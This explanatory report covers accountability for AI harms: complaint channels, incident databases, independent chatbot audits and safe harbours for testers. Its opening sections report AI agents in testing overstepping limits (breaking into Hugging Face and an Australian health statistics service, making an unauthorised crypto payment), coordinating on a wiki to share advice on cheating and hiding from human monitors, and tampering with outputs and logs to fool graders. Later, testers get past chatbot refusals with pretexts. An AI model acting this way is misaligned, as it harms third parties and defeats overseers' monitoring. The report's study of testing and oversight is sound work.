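Victims can miss things too, even when they have good logs and a capable security team. Hugging Face's disclosure does not mention an earlier event on May 26, when OpenAI's agents used exposed access tokens belonging to Hugging Face users to create a repository and a small relay program on the platform. OpenAI revealed this in August and said it had no evidence of a link with the July attack.

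The report of harm gave officials evidence that did not depend on OpenAI. In an August 3 letter, fifteen state attorneys general cited Hugging Face's count of attacker actions alongside press reports and OpenAI's own post (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told OpenAI to preserve its records and asked it to stop such tests until it could show that it could run them responsibly. OpenAI had already responded to the incident by blocking ExploitGym and, on July 25, stopping all training and use of the model mainly responsible. California sued in November.

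### The incidents that came to light afterwards

On July 28 OpenAI wrote that its review had found nothing else as severe or as large. That may still be true, but many smaller cases followed, and usually someone other than the affected organisation made them public.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, describes an incident that lasted about two months. Agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a nearly dormant programming site, and used its pages to swap advice on cheating and on hiding from human monitors. The site's moderators noticed enough to start deleting pages in June, and one agent then directed the others to a backup page.

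The public learned of the incident only in September, from Reuters and a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale collective. About half of the agents' account names referred to OpenAI. Anyone can choose such a name, so this is weak evidence on its own, but the researchers also found that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. OpenAI then confirmed the incident but did not say when it had learned of it. It argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such events.

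Later that month OpenAI confirmed four attempts to get into government and university data systems, according to *OpenAI's AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets* (Hensley, 2026), a summary of a *New York Times* report. One attempt succeeded on June 18, when an agent reached Australia's Medicare statistics service and some non-public files. The authorities found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. OpenAI told Australia about the breach, but Australia complained that it had taken about three months to do so.

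Smalley (2026) reported in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that Asymmetric, an outside security company, had followed traces on the web to link OpenAI's agents to 55 websites between March and September. Most of the data the agents collected was public, but Asymmetric also found attempts to locate exposed configuration files and retrieve results through unintended channels.

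By mid-October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) found that most had happened in May or June and that OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, on June 26, a model made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered the payment in September. The wallet's owner might have noticed the missing money but would have had little reason to suspect an AI test.

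OpenAI responded to these incidents by blocking live internet access during training and testing and monitoring all of that traffic for misaligned behaviour. If it has done both, the changes directly address the failures of June and July. Other developers have had similar gaps. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Anthropic had real-time monitoring during its own hacking tests but had not applied it to the relevant systems because of a misunderstanding with a partner.

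### Where a harmed person can complain

Hugging Face could publish its findings and expect OpenAI to answer, but most people need an official body to take up their complaint. These bodies have very different obligations to the people who complain.

| Where | Who may file | Must the body respond? | Does the complainant learn the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Anyone | No. It uses reports to spot patterns and does not resolve individual cases | Only if a public case follows |
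| State attorneys general | Usually any consumer, though rules vary | Generally no, though some offices forward complaints to the company | Sometimes the company's reply, rarely the outcome of an investigation |
| California's Office of Emergency Services, under SB 53 | Any member of the public | No. It may review the report | Not individually |
| Market surveillance authorities, under Article 85 of the EU AI Act | Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act | It must take the complaint into account | The article gives no such right |
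| European data-protection authorities | People whose data the company processes, or a nonprofit acting for them | Yes, and the complainant can go to court after three months of silence | Yes |

California's channel is the only one of the five designed for severe risks from AI, and it is narrow. O’Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists what counts as a "critical safety incident":

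- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control that results in death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring

The statute also requires the deception to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. From January 2027 it will publish an anonymised annual summary, so people who file reports may not be able to recognise their own.

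The break-in at Hugging Face probably would not qualify. Nobody died, and nobody has alleged damage near the $1 billion in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The remaining possible ground is deception. OpenAI found that its agents had sometimes tampered with their outputs or message logs to fool the automated graders, but it found little evidence that they had tried to fool human reviewers. A complainant could base an argument on the tampering, but the evidence was in OpenAI's logs, and Hugging Face could not have known about it on July 16. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like these.

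### Does Article 85 reach the makers of general-purpose models?

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or organisation may complain about a breach of any of the Act's provisions to a market surveillance authority, usually a national regulator. But under Article 88, only the European Commission can enforce the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. A national authority that received a complaint about OpenAI's assessment of severe risks could take note of it or pass it on, but could not enforce those duties.

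Article 89 of the Act gives a separate right to complain about breaches of those duties, but only to "downstream providers", meaning companies that build someone else's model into their own AI systems. Users do not qualify, and neither do companies whose only connection with the model is that it broke into their servers.

Article 75 provides a partial way round this where one company makes both the model and the product built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It gives the Commission's AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over the product, so a person could argue that an Article 85 complaint about ChatGPT belongs with the AI Office. Even if that argument succeeded, the complaint would concern the product's compliance, not the developer's duties for the underlying model.

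The Commission may still hear about an incident from the developer. It confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the German wiki but would not say when the report arrived. According to Nolan, serious incidents must be reported within 15 days, and the most severe within two days.

### Complaints about what ChatGPT told people

*WIRED* made a public-records request for complaints to the FTC that mentioned ChatGPT and received 200, filed between January 2023 and August 2025. Most were about ordinary matters such as cancelling a subscription, but at least seven alleged serious psychological harm, including delusions and paranoia. In one, a mother in Utah wrote that ChatGPT was advising her son not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous.

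These complaints are evidence that some users had alarming experiences, and they would justify asking for the chats. Seven out of 200 does not measure the share of users who come to harm, or the share of harmed users who complain. Someone in the middle of a delusion is unlikely to write to a trade regulator about it, while someone who cannot cancel a subscription has an obvious reason to.

OpenAI could produce something closer to a rate because it has access to users' conversations. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users it reported at the time. Many of those people may have shown the same signs before they used ChatGPT. Neither figure shows how many people ChatGPT harmed. Several families have gone to court over whether it caused harm.

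A false statement about a real person is easier to prove, because the person can compare the output with the facts. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence. Both claims were false, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained on Holmen's behalf to Norway's data-protection authority. It argued that OpenAI had broken the European rule that personal data must be accurate, and asked the authority to order a correction and impose a fine. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story. OpenAI responded that the complaint concerned an older version. noyb replied that the false information might still be in the model.

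The product had therefore improved before the complaint, so the complaint did not cause the improvement. A ruling was likely to be slow. noyb had filed a similar complaint in Austria in April 2024, which the Austrian authority passed to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base. That complaint was still open in March 2025. In Holmen's case, noyb directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company, hoping that the Norwegian authority would keep it. European law gives complainants the right to learn the result, but they may wait a long time for it.

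### Incident databases

Public databases collect reports like these so that researchers can find similar cases. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, usually as a link to a news article, and its editors group articles about the same event under one number. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a more automated monitor, in which software finds news stories and AI summarises them.

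Incident summaries can contain errors. The summary in OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) contradicts itself by describing agents gaining unauthorised access at Hugging Face and Modal, a cloud computing company, and then stating that "no agents left OpenAI's network". It also counts Modal as breached, although according to OpenAI the agents exploited a customer's program running there and did not compromise Modal's platform.

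Databases that rely on press reports also copy their simplifications. Hall's *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* introduces the Medicare case as access to government "health care records", while Hensley's summary specifies aggregate spending figures and some non-public files. A database editor who read only Hall's article could easily record the case as a breach of patient data.

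Categories in incident databases can also mislead. The AI Incident Database's *OpenAI models* page includes a Chinese surveillance system that its developers probably built on a Meta model. OpenAI is involved because one of the developers allegedly used its technology to debug the code, and because OpenAI uncovered the operation. Anyone who counts the entries on that page as failures of OpenAI's models would wrongly include this one.

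Even with perfect entries, the databases could not give an incident rate, because they lack the number of times a system was used, which the developer has. The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look. OpenAI's public total grew from 19 in mid-October to 27 in November, still far short of the 80 or more it reportedly acknowledged to California. Most of that difference could come from searching and disclosure, even if the models' behaviour did not change. A developer that searches its logs and publishes what it finds will have more entries than one that does neither.

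## Independent tests of systems already in use

A tester can measure a system's failure rate by using it a known number of times and counting the failures. Incident databases cannot provide this rate. An ordinary account is usually enough, although the company's terms of service may forbid the tests. Testing suits claims about a system's outputs rather than claims about what happens inside the company.

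*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) uses "external auditors" to mean people who assess an AI system without a contract with the company. These auditors often struggle to get the information they need, and once they publish, they risk retaliation and attacks on their methods. They can answer most of the attacks in advance by designing their tests carefully, though this can't prevent retaliation.

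### Running a test

1. **Choose a claim that the answers could contradict.** OpenAI's statement that it has built safety protections into ChatGPT for children is too loose. A claim that a chatbot refuses to explain how to hide an eating disorder is specific enough. If the company has claimed nothing specific, the tester can set a standard and state it beforehand. Birhane and colleagues mention the four-fifths rule in American hiring, under which no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the most successful group's.

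2. **Write the test cases before seeing any answers.** They should include some harmless requests, because a system that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Common Sense Media's *Risk Assessments*, which sets out how this American nonprofit tests technology for families, describes prompts modelled on what children and teenagers ask, in both single questions and longer conversations.

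3. **Record the version and settings.** These include the date, the product, the model's name, the account's stated age and country, and the full conversation. Chatbots can answer the same prompt differently on a second attempt, so each prompt needs several runs.

4. **Score the answers by written rules.** Ideally two people score each answer without knowing which product it came from, and the tester reports how often they disagreed.

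5. **Let the developer reply.** The researchers behind Gender Shades, a 2018 test of facial analysis software, sent their paper to the companies about seven weeks before it became public.

6. **Publish the method with the results.** It is sensible to hold back dangerous answers, and also some of the prompts, so that the developer can't simply fix the ones it has seen.

7. **Retest.** The old prompts show whether anything changed. The unpublished ones show whether the improvement goes beyond the original test.

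### How many tests a rare failure needs

If a system passes all n tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below about 3/n, but not that the rate is zero. A system that fails each test with probability p passes all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Tests | If none fails, the true rate is probably below | Chance of seeing a failure if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
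|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 in 20 | 6% |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 26% |
| 1,200 | 1 in 400 | 70% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 95% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Almost 100% |

To support a claim that its error rate is "fewer than 1 in 100,000", a company needs about 300,000 tests without an error. Pieces Technologies advertised roughly this rate for its medical software before settling with Texas. At one minute per answer, one person would need about two and a half years of full-time work to check them all.

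Refuting a company's claim that its system fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 cases can take far fewer tests than confirming it. Suppose a tester finds one failure in 1,000 randomly chosen cases. If the claim were true, the chance of finding any failure in a sample that small would be under 1%. An outsider who lacks the resources to confirm the claim can still produce good evidence against it.

This arithmetic assumes that the tests are independent, that they randomly sample the use the claim covers, and that the scorer catches every failure. If the scorer catches only half the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. It is also easy to run tests that aren't independent. A company that rephrases each of 300 questions a thousand times gets 300,000 answers. If the system handles all versions of a question alike, those answers provide closer to 300 tests' worth of evidence.

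A failure rate measured on hand-picked prompts describes only those prompts, because they aren't a random sample. A critic tends to pick prompts likely to cause trouble, so the rate will be higher than in ordinary use, perhaps by a factor of thousands. A developer that picks easy prompts will get a rate that is too low. Hand-picked prompts can still refute a claim that a system never does something, or show whether one product does better than another on the same questions.

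### Gender Shades and its follow-up

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial software that labels a face as male or female. They collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. A dermatologist provided the final skin-type labels. In April and May 2017 they ran the photographs through services sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

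Overall, the services were right 87.9% to 93.7% of the time, but their error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and between 20.8% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Worse photographs from the African parliaments could have explained this gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru checked the South African photographs separately. These were comparable in resolution to the European ones and covered a wide range of skin types. The pattern was the same, and every error Microsoft's service made on these photographs involved a darker-skinned woman.

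The study's results undermined the impression that each product worked about equally well for everyone. There was no official accuracy figure to refute, because none of the three companies had reported accuracy on existing benchmarks for this task in its documentation. Microsoft said only that its service "may not always be 100% precise".

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. The companies had not received the photographs between the two tests. The table shows the gap in error rates between each company's best and worst group, in percentage points.

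| Company | Named in the 2018 study? | Gap, 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

All three named companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the others after about six months. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, and they might have been improving just as fast, which weakens the comparison with them. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the study when they announced their updates, which is better evidence that it caused the changes.

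IBM also published its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%, but the researchers counted every answer. A customer who used every answer would have had an error rate much closer to the researchers' figure.

By 2020 Amazon had also faced a public test and updated its product. *Saving Face* (2020) reports gaps in labelling gender of 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon on a different set of faces, against 19.10 for another company, Clarifai. But the researchers found large gaps on other tasks, and they suggest that companies may fix only what outsiders have publicly tested. The fixes could also create new problems. IBM assembled a more varied collection of faces from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them.

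In June 2020 IBM left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. The protests over racial justice that summer were the more immediate cause, though campaigners had been citing Gender Shades for two years.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to hospitals, sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the Healthcare IT News article *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of American hospitals used it.

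Sepsis prediction models are usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Epic reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 for its model in its own documents. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan measured an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays.

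Epic replied that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up and left out the tuning a hospital should do before relying on the model. Such tuning may affect how many alerts staff receive, but a different alert threshold could not have improved the AUC of 0.63, because the AUC measures performance across all thresholds.

Epic and the researchers had also measured different things. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" but had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Epic's figure could therefore be correct and still mislead a hospital that wanted to know whether the model would help patients. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction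 Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the first model, so Michigan's result was poor but not the worst.

Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022. The first one had used antibiotic orders as a predictor, but a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) write in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the revision addressed earlier concerns about method and let hospitals adjust the model using their own records. They tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, including Michigan's, and measured AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model at the same sites. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to what outsiders found.

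The new model still produces many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The test may also slightly overstate the model's performance. On Epic's recommendation, the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

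Outside testing probably helped bring about the revision, although Epic might have replaced an ageing model anyway. By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations used the new model and more than 100 still used the old one.

### Chatbots and pretend teenagers

Chatbots are harder to test than a sepsis model because users can ask them anything and there is no agreed list of right answers. Several groups have still tried to test them, mostly by posing as teenage users.

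In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, reported on a test of ChatGPT. Its researchers invented three 13-year-olds, one interested in self-harm, one in eating disorders and one in drugs or alcohol, and wrote 20 prompts for each. Vilcarino (2025) reports that more than half of the 1,200 responses were harmful. Each prompt must have been run about 20 times on average. These repeats show that the harmful answers were not flukes, but the test covers only 60 prompts, which the group chose because they were risky.

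After the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake friend* (2025) reported harmful answers from ChatGPT, OpenAI responded that it trains the chatbot to encourage people who mention self-harm to contact professionals or people they trust. The response was accurate, since PBS reported that ChatGPT frequently offered help such as a crisis hotline, but it did not explain the harmful answers. *Fake friend* also found that ChatGPT neither verified ages nor recorded parental consent, although OpenAI's rules required users to be at least 13 and to have parental consent if they were under 18.

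OpenAI later introduced parental controls and software that estimates whether a user is under 18. Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, barred under-18s from its chatbots. The article *‘Among the worst we’ve seen’* presents these changes as responses to teenage suicides. The deaths, and the lawsuits that followed some of them, are a more likely cause of the changes than any single test.

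CCDH ran a broader test with CNN in November and December 2025. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence and tested ten chatbots with 18 scenarios. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that the group based these scenarios on real types of attack in the United States and the European Union. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that eight of the ten chatbots were willing to help. Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, and only Claude "reliably discouraged" the supposed attackers.

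Gizmodo reported that the chatbots gave the American accounts helpful answers 76% of the time and refused 20% of the time. These figures are averages over ten products with very different numbers of users, so they don't measure how likely a typical user would be to get help. The comparison between products is more useful.

Common Sense Media tests more conditions and publishes ratings. In November 2025 it assessed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI as sources of mental health support, using teen accounts and teen protections where these existed. Its report, *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), rated the risk "Unacceptable" but acknowledged that the chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide. The chatbots failed in less obvious cases, including eating disorders, mania and psychosis. Such a rating is a judgement about how bad the failures are, so a developer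 can dispute it more easily than a count of failures.

In a separate assessment of ChatGPT, Common Sense Media credited it with "meaningful progress" but found that it became less safe in long conversations. Testers who send only single prompts would miss this problem, no matter how many they send.

Even a fairly large test provides little data on each case when it covers many cases. In May 2026, Common Sense Media reported on more than 3,100 exchanges with five therapy apps across 13 conditions, and rated one of the most popular apps an "unacceptable" risk (*Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens*, 2026). Spread evenly, that is about 48 exchanges for each app and condition. An app that made no mistakes in 48 independent exchanges could still have a true failure rate as high as 6%.

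### Three common replies

Developers often say that testers use unrealistic prompts. Robbie Torney, who runs AI programmes at Common Sense Media, told Pluribus News that developers sometimes describe testers as "needing to work hard" to find weaknesses, but that getting round the safeguards in a test of three companion apps had been "all too easy". CCDH's researchers likewise got past ChatGPT's refusals by saying the information was for a presentation or a friend, excuses that would occur to most 13-year-olds.

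The reply that test prompts are unrealistic is much stronger when the finding is a percentage. CCDH's "more than half" doesn't show what share of teenagers' conversations go wrong, because teenagers ask about many other things. Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues collected keystrokes from AI apps on young people's phones to study what they actually type, and testers could use such data to choose prompts in realistic proportions. Unrealistic prompts can't easily explain why one chatbot refused a request that eight others helped with.

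A company may also reply that the test used an outdated version, as OpenAI did about the false murder story in Norway. This is a fair point if the company has withdrawn the old version and the new one passes the same test, but not if customers are still using the old version, as more than 100 healthcare organisations were with Epic's first sepsis model. Even after a fix, the test is still evidence about whether the original claim was true when the company made it. Retesting is especially important for chatbots, which change so often that almost any published test will be out of date.

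The complaint that testers used the wrong product is sometimes correct. In a test published on January 27, 2026, Common Sense Media examined xAI's chatbot Grok, including its "Kids Mode". Parents could turn this mode on in the mobile app but not on the web or on X, so a test of the website alone would have missed it. The group tested the mode itself and found that it made little or no difference. xAI did not appear to have published any information about the mode's safeguards, so the main safety claim was the name "Kids Mode".

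CCDH's test of Character.AI is more open to this objection. The researchers talked to a chatbot playing a character from a Japanese manga series. Its violent suggestions may partly reflect that role, but role-play is the product Character.AI sells. Gender Shades avoided the problem by testing the same services that companies sold to software developers.

### Which tests lead to change

Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and looked at selected auditors outside universities. They concluded that journalists' audits had the most impact. One investigation by the news site The Markup, for example, led to the end of an algorithm that favoured rich patients in cities when allocating liver transplants. Audits by civil society groups also often had consequences, commonly through the courts. The effects of academic audits were usually unclear when the audits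 were published.

That ranking is plausible, but the evidence for it is uneven. For journalism, Birhane and colleagues examined two of the most prominent outlets, which are prominent partly because their investigations had results, and did not count the investigations that had none. They also accept that academic work can have slow effects, citing Gender Shades as one example.

Their explanation for the differences is that audits tended to have more effect when they named a specific target and asked for a specific response. The academic papers seldom did this, and only 14% of the abstracts about products, models or algorithms used the word "accountability". *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) concludes from this that an audit needs to state the problem and the goal as well as the method. A request to stop offering one feature to one group of users is harder to evade than a statement that "more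 should be done", which a company can agree with and then do nothing about.

A Meta spokesperson told Axios that the company had made several changes because of a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* investigation (*Mixed messages on AI for teens*, 2025). It no longer allowed users to create AI characters under 18, or to instruct characters to act as if they were. Meta's own statement is stronger evidence that the investigation led to the changes than the timing of a product update would be.

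Legal power to demand access and impose penalties also helps. Britain's data-protection regulator, which has both powers, fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. Testers without such power can pass their results to someone who has it. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit from a consultancy, ORCAA, and set the audit's scope. According to Birhane and colleagues, HireVue did not announce that it would stop using facial analysis until a privacy group had filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission. Critics accused the company of misrepresenting ORCAA's findings.

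## Permission to test: terms of service, safe harbours and bug bounties

Most independent testers use ordinary accounts, and the major developers' contracts for those accounts forbid many of the requests that would expose a dangerous failure. Someone who asks a chatbot how to make a weapon, even just to test whether it refuses, is breaking the usage policy. The company usually can't tell from the request whether that person is a researcher.

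### What a researcher risks

The most likely penalty is a ban, since a company can close an account without a court order and may not have to give a reason. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist, without warning or explanation, who had shown that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". A few suspensions without refunds can cost hundreds of dollars, and researchers who use the same account for other work have more to lose.

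A company could also sue for breach of contract, or under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law. The act allows civil suits against people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they were given. It is unclear whether a cleverly worded prompt does either. OpenAI has made a similar argument. According to Longpre and colleagues, it sought to have the *New York Times*' lawsuit against it dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

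In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop companies from suing, and it may not cover much AI testing. A chatbot that encourages an eating disorder, for example, has no security flaw in the usual sense. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bug bounty platform HackerOne, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

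Some tests are legally risky even if the developer permits them, because a company cannot waive criminal law. In some countries, for example, it is a crime to generate certain images, even to test whether a model will produce them.

Researchers' fear of lawsuits is better documented than actual lawsuits against them. More than 350 AI researchers and professionals signed an open letter stating that legal risk was holding back independent research. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), which campaigns for legal protection of security research, cited the letter to the Copyright Office. It also pointed out that the Office had not required examples of litigation or legal threats before granting related exemptions, which suggests that the Council had few to offer. But researchers who drop a project out of caution leave no court record, so the small number of cases doesn't show that the fear is harmless.

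### Seven developers' rules in 2024, and one developer's in 2026

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere in early 2024. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their rules. The researchers found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

Several of the companies already had a safe harbour, a promise not to ban or sue researchers who test in good faith and within stated rules. But these promises mostly covered traditional security research, such as finding a way into someone else's account. Meta and Anthropic also kept the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which makes the promise much less useful to someone whose findings embarrass the company.

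The researchers asked for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue over good-faith research that followed established disclosure rules, and would not be the only judge of good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend accounts for such research.

One objection is that criminals would call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that legal protection would depend on what people did, judged afterwards, so someone who misused an answer would not have it. That works for lawsuits but less well for bans, because a company has to decide whether to block an account while the suspicious requests are still coming in. For bans, they propose letting universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers in advance, or offering a proper appeal afterwards. A parent testing a chatbot after a child was harmed would probably have only the appeal.

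Their evidence on bans came largely from their own and their colleagues' experience, a sample they acknowledged was skewed. They found that enforcement was often lax, so many people who broke the rules presumably heard nothing from the developers. The proposal's one traceable effect was that OpenAI, after reading an early draft, extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", though the researchers thought its scope was still somewhat ambiguous.

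Anthropic has changed less. In the May 2026 version of its public bug bounty policy, it still reserves "final and sole discretion" over whether someone is acting in good faith, although it generally presumes good faith if they follow its guidelines. The policy excludes jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards are supposed to block. Anthropic asks people who find one to send it by email.

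Anthropic promises not to sue over research done "in accordance with this Policy", but the policy is about faults in code and infrastructure. Someone who accepts the invitation to email a jailbreak therefore can't be sure the promise covers them. I am not aware of any sign that Anthropic would sue such a person, but a safe harbour exists mainly to reassure people about unlikely lawsuits.

Anthropic also asks researchers to wait for its written confirmation before publishing the vulnerabilities they find, though it supports their right to publish. Its policy sets no deadline for that confirmation, beyond a reference to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines.

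### The copyright decision

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. Researchers worried that a chatbot's safeguards might count as such a lock. The US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions every three years. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for one covering "trustworthiness" research on AI, including studies of biased or sexually explicit outputs.

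NTIA, the telecommunications agency that the Copyright Office must consult, supported enabling the research. But the Register of Copyrights can recommend an exemption only if most of the evidence shows that it meets the legal conditions (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024). The Register, Shira Perlmutter, concluded that the problems researchers described "arise from third-party control of online platforms" and not from Section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. She suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to help, and the request failed. An official quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) stressed that the Office was not taking a position on the research itself.

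The reasoning was better for researchers than the result, because they have less reason to fear Section 1201 if it is not what prevents their work. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reported that the Hacking Policy Council welcomed the decision as confirming that common techniques for testing AI do not violate the section. A court could still disagree, since the Office was deciding on an exemption and not on a particular researcher's conduct. Perlmutter was right about the main obstacle, because an exemption from copyright law would not have restored anyone's account.

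### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

A lawsuit by X, Elon Musk's social network, gives the best indication of how a contract claim against a critic might go. X sued CCDH, the group that later tested ChatGPT with invented teenagers, after CCDH criticised it for leaving disinformation on the platform. X alleged that CCDH had broken the platform's terms of service by scraping, or automatically collecting, posts for its research.

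A federal judge in California dismissed X's suit against CCDH in March 2024. The Knight First Amendment Institute and other free-speech groups had argued that companies should not be able to use contract claims to punish criticism or recover money for damage to their reputation. The judge took a similar view. X wanted compensation for advertisers' reaction to CCDH's reports but had not sued for defamation, which would have put the truth of the reports at issue.

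An AI developer that sued a tester over lost customers would face the same difficulty. But the ruling does not make every ban on scraping or testing unenforceable. A developer might do better if it could show direct harm, such as an overloaded server, and it could close the tester's account without suing. Defending a lawsuit is expensive even for the side that wins, and a graduate student is less likely than CCDH to defend one to the end.

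### A system for reporting flaws

A tester who has permission still has to get the result to someone who will act on it. In 2025 a group of 34 researchers and specialists proposed a shared four-part system for this, which Longpre and Appel summarise.

1. **A standard report.** Besides identifying the system and explaining how to reproduce the flaw, the report has tags that help the developer decide what to fix first. Software fills in some of the fields when the tester submits it.

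2. **Published rules of engagement.** Each developer states what testers may do and which flaws it wants to hear about. The group wanted this to include safety and trustworthiness, because most AI bounties at the time covered only security.

3. **A safe harbour.** If there is no evidence that a tester broke the rules, the developer should commit not to take legal action. That is a real shift from policies under which the company alone decides who acted in good faith.

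4. **A Disclosure Coordination Center.** This body would pass reports to everyone who needs them, including other developers, companies that build on the model and government agencies. It would also set a waiting period before the public learns of a sensitive flaw, and handle requests to extend it.

The last part addresses a problem particular to AI. A flaw in one model often exists in its competitors too, and many apps run on another company's model without making this obvious. CCDH and CNN, for instance, found that eight of ten chatbots were willing to help a supposed teenager plan violence. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks researchers who find a vulnerability in several AI services to report it separately to each company. Following this policy would have meant eight reports, possibly under eight sets of rules, with no way of reaching companies the researchers hadn't tested.

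Coordinated reporting is designed to get flaws fixed, but a critic may also want the developer's public claim corrected. That claim stands during the waiting period, and after the fix the developer can dismiss the finding as out of date. A tester who wants the record corrected should therefore agree on a publication date at the start. Some delay is clearly justified for a flaw that could help someone build a weapon. Delay is much harder to justify when a chatbot gives teenagers bad dieting advice, because publishing that finding helps parents and is of almost no use to attackers.

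### HackerOne's safe harbour

HackerOne (2026) turned part of this into standard text in January 2026 with its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service and support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised research.

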